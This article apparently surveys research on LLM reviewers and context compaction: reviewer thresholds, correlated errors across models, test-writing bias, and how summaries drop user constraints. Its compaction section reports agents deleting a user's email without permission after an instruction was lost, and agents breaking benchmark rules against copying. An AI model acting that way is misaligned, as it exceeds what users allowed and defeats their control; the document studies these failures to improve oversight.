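The first measure, d′, is discrimination, or how well the reviewer tells good work from bad. The second, c, is the threshold, or criterion. It is zero for a balanced reviewer, positive for one that is reluctant to flag and negative for one that flags readily. Suppose a change to a reviewer's context moves it from *H* = 0.80 and *F* = 0.20 to *H* = 0.70 and *F* = 0.12.

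| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.842 | −0.842 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| After | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.524 | −1.175 | 1.70 | 0.33 |

The false-alarm rate has fallen by 40%, but the reviewer distinguishes errors from correct work only about as well as before. It now flags an error only on stronger evidence, so it also misses more errors.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri also gave the models 929 faulty solutions to measure the hit rate. The threshold became more lenient in all 15 combinations, and 13 of these shifts were significant after correction for multiple tests, but none of the 15 changes in discrimination was. For example, Ministral's published hit rate fell from 96.9% to 95.7% and its false-alarm rate from 69.1% to 62.6%. These rates give a threshold (c) of −1.18 before and −1.02 after, so Ministral was still very quick to object, but slightly less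 so. Its discrimination (d′) barely changed, from 1.37 to 1.40. A small gain in discrimination is still possible, because the test for d′ was only half as sensitive as the test for c and most of the estimated changes in d′ were slightly positive.

The results of Khullar and colleagues show a different kind of damage. If the ratings of working and broken patches follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to a d′ of 3.3, 0.92 to 2.0 and 0.89 to 1.7. Rating a patch from the turn that produced it therefore makes it harder to tell working patches from broken ones, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

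### When a more lenient reviewer does no harm

Whether a shifted threshold matters depends on how much of the work is faulty and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose the reviewer in the worked example checks 100 pieces, and a missed error is as bad as a false alarm. If 10 pieces are faulty, the original threshold produces 20 mistakes (2 missed errors and 18 false alarms) and the lenient one about 14 (3 and 11). If 80 are faulty, the original still produces 20 and the lenient one about 26. The two thresholds produce the same number of mistakes when the faulty share *e* satisfies 0.10*e* = 0.08(1 − *e*), which gives about 44%.

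In the experiment, models with an earlier exchange in their context raised fewer false alarms than models without one, and caught almost as many errors. Hit rates fell by 0.3, 1.6 and 1.2 percentage points, while false-alarm rates fell by 2.8, 3.5 and 6.5 points. By the same calculation, the more lenient models make fewer mistakes overall unless more than about 90%, 69% or 84% of the solutions, respectively, are faulty. Most of the lost alarms were also of no use. One of the researchers read 50 of Ministral's false alarms and judged 41 simply wrong and 8 defensible under a stricter reading. The remaining one seemed to reveal a mistake in the human label.

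When the two Qwen models reasoned before giving a verdict, the earlier audit and repair no longer improved their average accuracy on good and bad solutions. It still lowered their false-alarm rates by 1.3 and 1.1 points compared with the control exchange, but those rates were already down to about 6% without an earlier exchange. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had dropped two Gemma models that didn't respond to changes in the instructions, and in one of them the earlier exchange raised false alarms by 1.58 points. They tested no leading commercial model.

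Reviewing each piece in a separate call would at least keep the reviewer's threshold for objecting from depending on what it checked before. In a single conversation, a reviewer might go easier on the second piece than on the first, and anyone counting objections could mistake that for better work. The experiment used only one earlier exchange, so it can't show whether leniency keeps growing as the reviewer checks more pieces.

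A reviewer's false alarms can lead a model to replace correct answers with wrong ones. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own answers detected more errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy didn't improve significantly. After 18 such false rejections, the revising model kept 15 answers unchanged and made the other three wrong, so a model that revised more often in response would have lost more correct answers.

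Anthropic warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even in sound work, and that trying to fix them all leads to needless code. It suggests limiting the reviewer to problems that affect correctness or the stated requirements. Another option is to check the objections before acting on them. In OSVerify, which Liu describes, one agent proposes errors in a proof and another validates them. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in a number theory paper in 12 rounds of review, while OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found one. Liu helped develop the system and selected the case, so it shows that the design can succeed but not how often.

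Instructions can directly move a model's threshold for flagging errors, but the effect varies by model. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri told their models to be as lenient as possible, the false-alarm rate fell by 13.9 points for Ministral and 4.1 for Qwen3.6-27B. That instruction had little effect on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but an equally strong instruction to be strict raised its false-alarm rate by 12.3 points.

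## Which errors does a fresh copy of the same model still miss?

A fresh context removes what the model has written in a conversation, but not what it learned in training. Suppose an entry in a crate ledger reads "2 gross arrived", and the model takes a gross to be 100 instead of 144, so it adds 200 instead of 288. A reviewer running the same model in a new session also adds 200 and approves the total. Fresh contexts help with copied mistakes and with slips that vary between calls, but not with false beliefs or habitual misreadings, because every new call has the same ones.

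*Verification Mirage* measured how often such errors return when six small vision models answer medical image questions. When a model got a question wrong and tried again in a new context, without seeing its first answer, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the old error or were compatible with it. When the models instead judged their answers in a new context, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. After adjusting for each model's general leniency, bias towards their own wrong answers still raised the odds of acceptance by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5.

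Larger models reviewing text show a similar pattern. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 review the Korean pieces with planted errors. Of the errors found by at least one of two fresh reviews, an average of 52% were found by both. The overlap between a fresh review and a self-review in the original conversation was 60%. If the context determined which errors the model noticed, the second figure should have been lower.

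### How much a second reviewer can add

Suppose two reviewers each catch 30% of the errors in a piece of work. If their misses are independent, the second catches 30% of the 70% that the first missed, which adds 21 points and brings the total to 51%. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing and the total stays at 30%. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. The correlation φ between their misses is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, and when each reviewer catches a share *r* of the errors, the pair catches

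C = 1 − (1 − r)² − φ r(1 − r)

If each reviewer catches 30% of the errors, two reviewers together catch a fraction 0.51 − 0.21φ, where φ is the correlation between their catches. A correlation of 0.4 gives about 43%. Correlation matters more with more reviewers. Five independent reviewers would catch 83% of the errors, while five that miss the same ones would still catch 30%.

Adding reviewers also increases false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 20% of correct pieces of work, two independent reviewers together flag 36%. Catching more errors this way is therefore less useful if nobody checks the objections.

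### Different models often make the same mistakes

Using a different model for the second review lowers the correlation between errors but does not eliminate it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a public leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected from random choices among three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

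More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Sharing a developer raised agreement by only about 2 points on HELM and 7 on the other leaderboard, after adjusting for accuracy and other characteristics. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Errors in the answer key may contribute to the trend. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing a mistake, and this would happen most often to accurate models.

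Shared mistakes distort reviews. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader marked wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same company. The grader also marked down stronger models when they correctly answered questions it had got wrong.

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that a panel of *k* models is worth:

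n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding models to the panel can't raise *n*, the effective number of independent votes, above 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%, and on two similar tests the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the shared errors are differences of interpretation. But the vote also scored below the best single model on a test with a firmer answer key. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3% for a vote among 15 models and 90.5% for the best one, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

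Results for the leading models of 2026 are more encouraging. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked agents' work against lists of criteria. On average, the criteria that two of them misjudged overlapped by only 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding. The 60% figure covers only cases where both models had already failed, so it doesn't contradict this result. The overlap is still well above the roughly 4% and 7% expected if each model had erred at random at its overall rate.

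Some of the remaining difference comes from how strict each model is. On coding work, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. A second model that is more or less strict than the first will flag different "errors" even if it knows nothing more.

### Review by another company's model

To test cross-model review, Song had GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash review the 30 pieces that Claude Opus 4.6 had written and planted errors in. Together with the earlier reviews by Opus itself, this made 900 sessions. The main comparison gives each side two reviews and counts the planted errors that at least one of them found. Every review took place in a fresh context with only the piece to read.

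| Comparison | Same model twice | One review by each model |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 twice, or Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (30 pieces) | 64 of 150 (42.7%) | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice, or Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (29 pieces) | 76 of 145 (52.4%) | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair's 14-point lead over two Opus reviews is statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 6.7 to 22.0 points. Its 4.1-point lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews is not, since that interval runs from −2.1 to 10.3. (The second comparison leaves out a piece on which a GPT-5.4 session failed.)

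The gain over two Opus reviews could come from GPT-5.4 noticing different things from Opus, or from it being the better reviewer. In the run behind the first comparison, a single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Opus reviews together. A stronger reviewer would raise coverage even if being a different model gave it no special advantage. Separating these causes would require outside reviewers about as able as the author model, or pieces written by both models and reviewed by both. Song's design has neither, and GPT-5.4 also ran in a different agent program with its own instructions.

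Some evidence suggests that the two models notice different errors. Of the 85 errors that the mixed pair found, 35 appeared in both reviews. If the reviews had been independent, they would have shared about 24 errors and found about 96 in total, so the misses were correlated but far from identical. Averaged over all runs, Opus and GPT-5.4 shared 46% of the errors that either found, and Opus and Gemini 2.5 Flash shared 37%. However, reviewers that find few errors also tend to overlap less.

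The size of the gain depends on which runs are compared. The three fresh Opus reviews of the whole set found 56, 37 and 29 errors, a large spread for the same model and prompt. Mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors and pairs of Opus reviews between 30.0% and 42.7%, so the worst mixed pair did slightly better than the best Opus pair. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer brought the total to 58.0%, 1.3 points more than the best mixed pair. When Song repeated the analysis on published results from another set of error-detection tests, the mixed pair's gain was 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

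A weak outside reviewer is no improvement on a fresh copy of the same model. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached an F1 score of at most 27.0, compared with 28.6 for a fresh copy of Opus. Fresh Opus reviews beat every outside condition on code, but every outside condition beat every same-model one on tutorials. Outside reviewers also raise false alarms because of gaps in their own knowledge. A keyword search attributed 187 of their 1,995 false findings to such gaps, and in most of these the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist.

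### Giving the same model more to go on

A fresh copy can still catch such errors if it has new information. *VeriHarness*, from Google and the University of Cambridge, is the strongest case for this. It uses one model throughout and no reference answers. The model attempts a task ten times, and then new calls to the same model compare the results and check them against the files that came with the task.

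In an example from the paper, the task asks for a company's 2025 revenue. Two attempts give 100 million dollars, from a draft report, and a third gives 120 million dollars, from the final one. One call examines only the points on which the attempts disagree. It finds in the version history that the final report replaced the draft, and picks 120 million. A separate call examines only the points on which they all agree. It checks the source and finds that the currency is euros, not dollars. Voting could not have exposed this error because all three attempts made it. A third call, without access to either conversation, reads both sets of findings and corrects the best attempt.

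*VeriHarness* tested this on five sets of long office and programming tasks. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote over ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Same model picks the best attempt, with access to the files | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness picks the best attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness picks and corrects it | 53.4 | 56.1 |
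| Best of the ten, chosen with the graders' scores | 62.7 | 63.1 |

The full method scored 6.2 points higher than a single attempt with Gemini and 6.4 points higher with Opus, while voting over the same ten attempts gained less than one point. About half of the gain from picking among the attempts came from access to the files, and the rest came from telling the model what to check. People wrote part of that guidance, in the form of 18 short guides to reading evidence and to common failures, such as a blank cell in a workbook. Without these guides, the scores fell to 51.3 and 53.8.

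The method works best when the attempts disagree. In one set of tasks, all ten of Opus's attempts gave the same value for 917 of the points that the graders checked, and 34% of those values were wrong. Where the attempts differed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time. Picking an attempt gained 6.1 points on tasks with disagreement and 0.6 on tasks without, partly because choosing among ten matching answers can't change much. Corrections can fix shared errors, and the call that looks for them raised Opus's average by 3 points when it worked alone. But in about 70% of the shared errors that it missed, it had confirmed a correct intermediate result when the mistake was in a later step.

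This costs more than a single review. With Opus, picking one of the ten attempts cost $3.92 per task, and correcting it cost about three times as much. Both costs are in addition to the cost of generating the attempts.

*Verification Mirage* applied a similar idea to the medical images. The model answers again without seeing its first answer, and another call turns the difference between the two answers into one neutral question about the image. A third call, which sees neither answer, looks only for the detail that the question asks about, and a last call decides which answer the observation supports. This cut the share of wrong answers that the models accepted to 39.5%. But average accuracy on right and wrong answers reached only 61.2%, compared with 50% for guessing, so a narrower question gives a weak model only limited help.

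### Tests and proof checkers

Running a program gives the reviewer evidence that does not come from the model's weights. But the model usually writes the tests too, so the expected results still come from those weights. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write programs for tasks from three benchmarks and kept faulty programs whose faults were hard to detect. The same models then wrote tests. A test counted as catching a fault only if the faulty program failed it and a correct program passed it.

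Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty program caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a fresh context from the task description alone caught 25%. Even in a fresh context, models that saw the faulty program as well as the description caught 13.2 points fewer faults than with the description alone, and hardly more than with the program alone. Asking them to reason first or to check their tests did not close the gap. All the test sets ran nearly every line of the programs, so the difference probably lies in the tests' expected outputs. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that only 2.98% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code exposed the bug.

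The model should write the tests before it sees the code. Even then, three quarters of the faults got through, though Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately chose faults that few tests expose. Faults would also get through if the model misunderstood the task in the same way when writing the code and the tests, because the faulty program would pass the faulty test. Tests from the user or an existing project don't have this weakness.

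Proof checkers give firmer evidence, but only about whether a proof of a formal statement is valid. In Lean, the most widely used one, a small core program checks every step of a proof. As *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out, this program does not check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. A model that mistranslates a theorem can therefore write a proof that passes the checker but does not prove the intended theorem.

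Mechanical checks can catch some of these mistranslations. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes one check that evaluates a formal statement numerically and another that looks for empty proofs, such as those that rely on contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows. These checks found mistakes that all the model reviewers had missed, but a formal statement that covers fewer cases than the original often passes them.

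In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of statistical learning theory in Lean, three false statements survived several rounds of review by the AI itself. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger rewrites of the proofs. A person found the problem by constructing counterexamples. The project now recommends having someone review each statement before the agent tries to prove it, and rechecking the statement as well as the proof after repeated failures.

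## What is lost when the history is replaced by a summary?

A fresh-context reviewer reads finished work, but an agent that fills its context window halfway through a job has to continue unfinished work. Most agent software handles this by compaction, which replaces the agent's history with a summary. Benchmark scores suggest that agents often lose little performance this way, but the summaries leave out more than the scores indicate, especially the rules the agent was meant to follow.

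### How compaction works

The software running the agent counts the tokens in the context and starts a compaction when the count reaches a threshold. Most agent programs set it at 90 to 95% of the window, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. The software then adds a message to the conversation asking for a summary. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the message that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, uses. It asks for a "handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task", covering progress and key decisions, constraints and user preferences, the remaining steps, and any data needed to continue.

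Next, the software builds a new context around the summary. Agents differ in what else they carry over word for word. In the set-up that Salle and colleagues tested, the software keeps only the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and the summary replaces everything else, including the user's original request. The method in *RECAP* (2026) also keeps the original request and the agent's last action with its result. A rule in the user's first message can therefore disappear in the first set-up but not with RECAP's method.

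Codex puts a preface before the summary, explaining that another model started the task and that its tools are still available in the state it left them. The agent then works until the context fills again and is summarized again. The second summary covers the first summary and the new work, so a detail that the first one omitted is lost unless the agent comes across it again. Codex warns users that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

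The software usually keeps the full history in storage, so it could avoid this by summarising that history afresh each time. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) calculates that with Claude Fable 5, reading 800,000 tokens of history costs $8, and writing a 100,000-token summary costs $5 and takes about 26 minutes. That is too slow and expensive to do for every user message, so agents carry the old summary forward.

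### Why no summary is safe for every question

Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, give the basic argument in a few lines. A summary is shorter than the history, so different histories can produce the same summary. Write C(H) for the summary of a history H, and suppose that

C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂.

If two histories, H₁ and H₂, are compacted into the same summary, the model can't reliably answer a later question from that summary when the answer differs between them, however capable the model is.

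A summary preserves a detail only if its writer foresaw the need for it or happened to include it. For example, two warehouses might each hold 130 crates. In the first, the last 40 came from one supplier. In the second, 25 came from that supplier and 15 from another. Both summaries read "130 crates in stock", so if the second supplier recalls its crates, a model that has only the summaries can't tell which warehouse is affected. A longer summary would have helped only if it had included the suppliers, and the model had no particular reason to include them before the recall.

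Tirmazi and colleagues formalize this using communication complexity, the study of how much two parties must tell each other to solve a problem. In the one-way version, Alice holds some data and sends Bob a single message. Bob then receives a question Alice has not seen and must answer it from her message. The one-way communication complexity is the length of the shortest message that keeps Bob's error rate below a chosen level. They prove that the smallest summary from which an agent can answer a given set of questions, at a given error rate, has exactly this length.

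The proof treats the model call that writes the summary as Alice and the later call that reads it as Bob, so the same pair of functions describes both situations. The result is useful because mathematicians have already worked out the shortest message for many kinds of question.

One example concerns an agent that scans a program and records the outside packages it uses. Later, the user asks whether any of them appears on a list of packages with known security flaws. The list could name any package, so the summary has to determine the recorded set exactly. For *N* packages, each identified by *m* bits, that takes at least

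N × (m − log₂ N) bits.

With 1,000 packages and 64-bit identifiers, a summary needs at least about 54,000 bits and the full list of identifiers takes 64,000, so summarising saves little.

The paper also compares shortening a history by dropping some of the original items with shortening it by writing a new message. A new message can be much shorter. Suppose there are 1,024 possible items, each with a 10-bit name, and the agent must remember which ones it has seen. A new message can record this in 1,024 bits, using one yes-or-no bit per item, while a method that can only keep or drop the original names needs room for 10,240 bits.

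A lower bound applies to any summariser, but even when a short enough summary exists, a language model may not be able to write it or read it back. The theorem covers only one compaction, and it assumes that nobody chooses the question by looking for gaps in the summary.

Tirmazi and colleagues also compared a commercial system with the theoretical best. They put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into a conversation and had Anthropic's compaction service shorten it with Claude Opus 4.8. They stated in the prompt that the summary would be used only to answer whether a given address had been on the list. In each of three runs, they asked 200 such questions, half about addresses on the list and half about others. The error rates were 0.505, 0.535 and 0.555, no better than guessing. With the full list in context, the same model's error rate was 0.02.

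The summaries were about 14,000 bits long and mostly described the kinds of addresses in the list. A Bloom filter of the same size, a standard data structure for this task, would have answered about a third of the questions incorrectly. The test is designed to be hard for a prose summary, and any agent with disk access could have saved the list to a file.

### Compaction and benchmark scores

Salle and colleagues ran the most realistic test so far of whether compaction stops agents from finishing long jobs. They used one agent program, OpenCode, and three benchmarks. In PaperBench, the agent writes the code to reproduce a machine learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program from a copy that it can run but not read, plus the documentation. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours to improve a small language model by further training. The main models were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which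 have context windows of about a million tokens, and the older GPT-5.3-Codex, which has 400,000. (They also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its context grew so slowly that it rarely needed compaction.)

They first varied the threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, Opus 4.6 averaged 4.9 compactions per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 and GPT-5.3-Codex almost 28. At the highest, each averaged two or fewer. Scores barely changed for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token windows. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on PaperBench at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 from 260,000 upwards, where it matched the others. Its ProgramBench scores stayed flat, and the PostTrainBench results were too noisy to interpret for any model.

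The number of compactions alone doesn't account for the drop. GPT-5.4 did as well as usual even in runs with 16 or more compactions, while GPT-5.3-Codex began to decline after about eight. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries, or that models with longer context windows may have had more practice during training at continuing from a summary. Their data can't separate these explanations.

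The evidence for "no effect" is also modest. It comes from three papers, two programs and six training tasks, with two runs of each per setting, so a loss of a few points could go unnoticed. For the million-token models, 380,000 tokens is only 38% of the window, so the test doesn't show how they behave when the context is nearly full.

Salle and colleagues then fixed the threshold at 160,000 tokens and compared five strategies.

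| Strategy | What happens at compaction | PaperBench scores |
|---|---|---|
| Self-summary | The working model summarises the history | 0.59 for GPT-5.4, 0.38 for GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Pruning tool outputs | As self-summary, but the software also clears older tool results along the way | Close to self-summary for every model |
| Saving the history | As self-summary, but the full history goes into a file that the summary points to | About 0.24 for GPT-5.3-Codex, little change for the others |
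| Removing reasoning | The software deletes older reasoning before the model writes the summary | 0.43 for GPT-5.4, no drop for the others |
| Smaller summariser | Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the summary | 0.43 for GPT-5.4, 0.18 for GPT-5.3-Codex, little change for Opus 4.6 |

None of the alternatives beat plain self-summary on any benchmark. The choice made no significant difference on ProgramBench. Most of the losses on PaperBench came from removing reasoning or using a weaker summariser, but GPT-5.3-Codex also did worse when the software saved the full history to a file. Each of these strategies hurt some models but not others, so a developer can't assume that a method tested on one model will suit another.

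The file containing the whole history didn't help, even though it made compaction lossless in principle. This is probably because an agent has to suspect that something is missing before it looks for it, and a summary doesn't indicate what it left out.

### How files on disk hide the loss

In these benchmarks, the goal never changes, no user interrupts, and the agent's work accumulates in files. After a compaction, the agent can open the program it was writing and see how far it got. Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly". They cite published results in which an agent built on GPT-5 that relied on compaction scored 70.5 on a web research test, but 0.1 on a test where the answer depended on almost every line of the input.

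In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the files contribute. They collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts: 79 web searches, 96 software repairs and 25 office tasks. They stopped each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and had one of twelve models compress the history to a tenth of its length. A fixed agent then continued from the summary, with no more actions than the original run took after that point.

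The agent completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, with a high of 68.5% using summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve summarizers, and a low of 46.0% using those by the weakest. Part of the shortfall may come from the limit on actions, since even an agent with its full history might need a few more steps than one particular successful run took. The software histories also averaged only 8,800 tokens, which no real system would compact.

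The comparison between search and coding is more informative than the overall score. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the twelve summarisers for runs with a summary. The last two columns are for coding runs in which the agent had neither history nor summary.

| Point of compaction | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, files only | Coding, restarted from original files |
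|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 48.5 |
| 50% | 42.6 | 72.7 | 58.1 | 35.5 |
| 75% | 34.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 | 15.6 |

Later compaction made search harder, because more of the evidence existed only in the history, but it made coding easier, because more of the work was already in the files. When compaction came three quarters of the way through, an agent that had seen neither the history nor a summary still completed 71.9% of the coding tasks by reading the half-repaired program. The summary added another 14 points, presumably by recording things the files don't show, such as which repairs had already failed. At the earliest compaction point, the summary added nothing.

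Chen and colleagues also examined the failures. When a summary left out something critical, the agent was 18.2 points more likely to repeat work it had already done, and it often ran out of actions. Other failures came from summaries that presented a guess as fact.

### Which instructions disappear

An agent can't recover a rule from files if the rule was never written in one. ProgramBench states three rules only once, in the first message: the agent must not copy the original program's source or binary, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. When the agent's own summary replaces the history, these rules survive only if each new summary repeats them. OpenCode's summarising prompt includes an explicit request for "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist".

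Salle and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check every summary for the three rules. (One of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing its verdicts, and the two mostly agreed. Where they disagreed, the judge had usually been too generous, so the real losses may be slightly larger.)

| What the summaries lacked | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of rules missing, out of three | 0.51 | 1.76 | 2.73 |
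| Share of summaries missing at least one rule | 43% | 90% | 99% |
| Share of summaries missing all three rules | 0% | 25% | 80% |

Across the models, the first summary of a run lacked 0.92 rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The loss builds up because each summary draws on the one before, so once a summary drops a rule, later ones don't restore it. Some of the rise comes from the mix of models, since the GPT models dropped more rules than Opus 4.6 and make up more of the later summaries because they compacted far more often.

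In these runs, the agents that broke the rules had started before the first compaction, so the runs don't support the idea that agents cheat because they have lost the rules. Salle and colleagues point out that cheating could even cause the rules to be lost, if an agent that is already breaking a rule is less likely to write it into its summary.

To see what happens when a person is giving instructions, they turned to SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between programmers and agents. They took 44 sessions with at least one compaction, and a model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated beforehand. The next summary kept 81% of them. (A judge from a different company's model family put the loss at 24.5% instead of 19%.) The losses were very uneven:

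- Specifications of what to build went missing 6.2% of the time.
- Instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, went missing 35.9% of the time.
- Limits on what the agent may touch went missing 36.8% of the time.

The last two rates are about six times the first. Salle and colleagues think that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, and an agent can continue without knowing it was supposed to stay out of a certain folder. A benchmark that scores the finished program wouldn't detect the difference either.

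### Deleting email without permission

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether losing an instruction changes what an agent does. They had in mind a February 2026 Business Insider report that an alignment director at Meta had watched an agent called OpenClaw delete her email, although she had told it to confirm before acting.

In their version, an agent running on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox and suggested deletions. It could list, read and delete messages, but had been told "don't act until I tell you to". When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and a scripted message such as "continue" followed. None of the scripted messages authorised a deletion.

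In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but it deleted email afterwards in 30. The summary included the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted email in 2 of those (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction (37%). When the user restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

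That remaining 13% suggests that the missing sentence is only part of the problem. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the summary also redescribed the task, from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam, and a restated rule would conflict with that description. The zero before compaction is an imperfect control because it comes from the earlier part of the same sessions, so it doesn't show how often the agent would have misread "continue" with its full history in view.

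Wang and colleagues then built a larger test of what they call side constraints, which are instructions about how the agent should do a task, rather than the task itself. They wrote 15, inserted each into 150 long contexts (chats, tool-using sessions and web research), and found that on average 17% survived compaction. Salle and colleagues correctly quote this figure, but it describes harsher conditions than the 81% from real sessions. Most of the summarisers were open models, and the average includes two methods that don't use a language model to summarise and kept almost nothing. The constraint was usually in the first message. In the chats, it was also followed by over a hundred separate conversations on similar topics, joined end to end, so a summariser might have treated it as part of something finished long ago.

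Better conditions help, but not reliably. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of the constraints, depending on the setting. On a separate set of 126 naturally occurring constraints from software bug reports, no method kept more than 28.6%.

Retention reached about 90% in the tool-using sessions when contexts were only 10,000 tokens long, and it fell as the context grew. Constraints near the end of the context usually survived more often than those at the start, and labelling a constraint as important also helped. With Anthropic's summarising prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9.1% of plainly worded constraints in the tool-using sessions and 22.0% of those introduced as important. Instructions about how to work were again the type most often lost.

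This suggests that it helps to state a lasting rule as a rule and repeat it after a compaction. But the best wording still left most constraints unprotected, so Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read only the user's messages and copy any side constraint into a separate list, which the software attached to every new summary. The list held 90 to 95% of the constraints in all three kinds of context. They also asked the model a question with two possible answers, one of which broke the constraint. It chose correctly about 54% of the time with the summary alone, little better than chance, and 93 to 96% of the time with the list attached.

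The method works because it doesn't use a single model call to judge both what matters for the task and what the user has forbidden. It also adds little overhead, since the tool-using sessions averaged only nine user messages per 100,000 tokens. At that ratio, an agent could keep every user message word for word.

### Hiding old tool outputs instead

Most of an agent's context is usually the results of its actions, such as files it opened, commands it ran and pages it fetched. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) compared summaries with a much cruder method that replaces older tool outputs with a placeholder and keeps everything else. They tested both methods on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with five model configurations. Hiding the outputs halved the cost compared with keeping everything, and it solved as many bugs as summarising did, sometimes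 slightly more. Combining the two methods cost 7% less than hiding alone and 11% less than summarising alone.

This fits the evidence about files. An agent can reopen a file, so hiding an old copy does little harm, while an instruction from the user exists nowhere else and stays in view. Salle and colleagues raise two reservations. The sessions were much shorter than their own, and both methods kept the original task in the context, so neither could lose the task's rules. On a long enough job, even a history without old outputs will fill the context window. In their own tests, adding tool-output pruning to summaries did about as well as using summaries alone.

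Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, extend the idea to avoid summarising altogether. The agent labels each stretch of its work as exploration or action and notes which exploration each action relied on. When the context gets too long, the software removes the oldest actions first, because their effects are already in the files, and it never removes anything the user wrote. They report one session that completed 89 tasks in a row over 80 million tokens, as accurately as separate sessions did. The separate sessions did equally well, so the tasks evidently didn't depend on one another. The result therefore shows that a long history did no harm, but not that the agent could still use it. The method also depends on the agent labelling its work correctly, and frequent deletions can raise costs because providers charge less for text that hasn't changed since the last call.

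KVMEM, a system by Chai and colleagues, avoids the need for foresight in another way. It stores the internal state that the model computed when it first read each part of the history, and at every step it loads back the parts that seem most relevant to that step. Because KVMEM chooses what to load after the need arises, a supplier's name that seemed unimportant on Monday can return when the recall comes on Thursday. On a set of long software tasks, Qwen3.8-27B solved 48.4% this way and 43.8% with compaction alone. The method needs direct control over how the model runs, so it works for open models on a user's own machine but not for models accessed through a company's service.

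## Do summaries carry the error forward?

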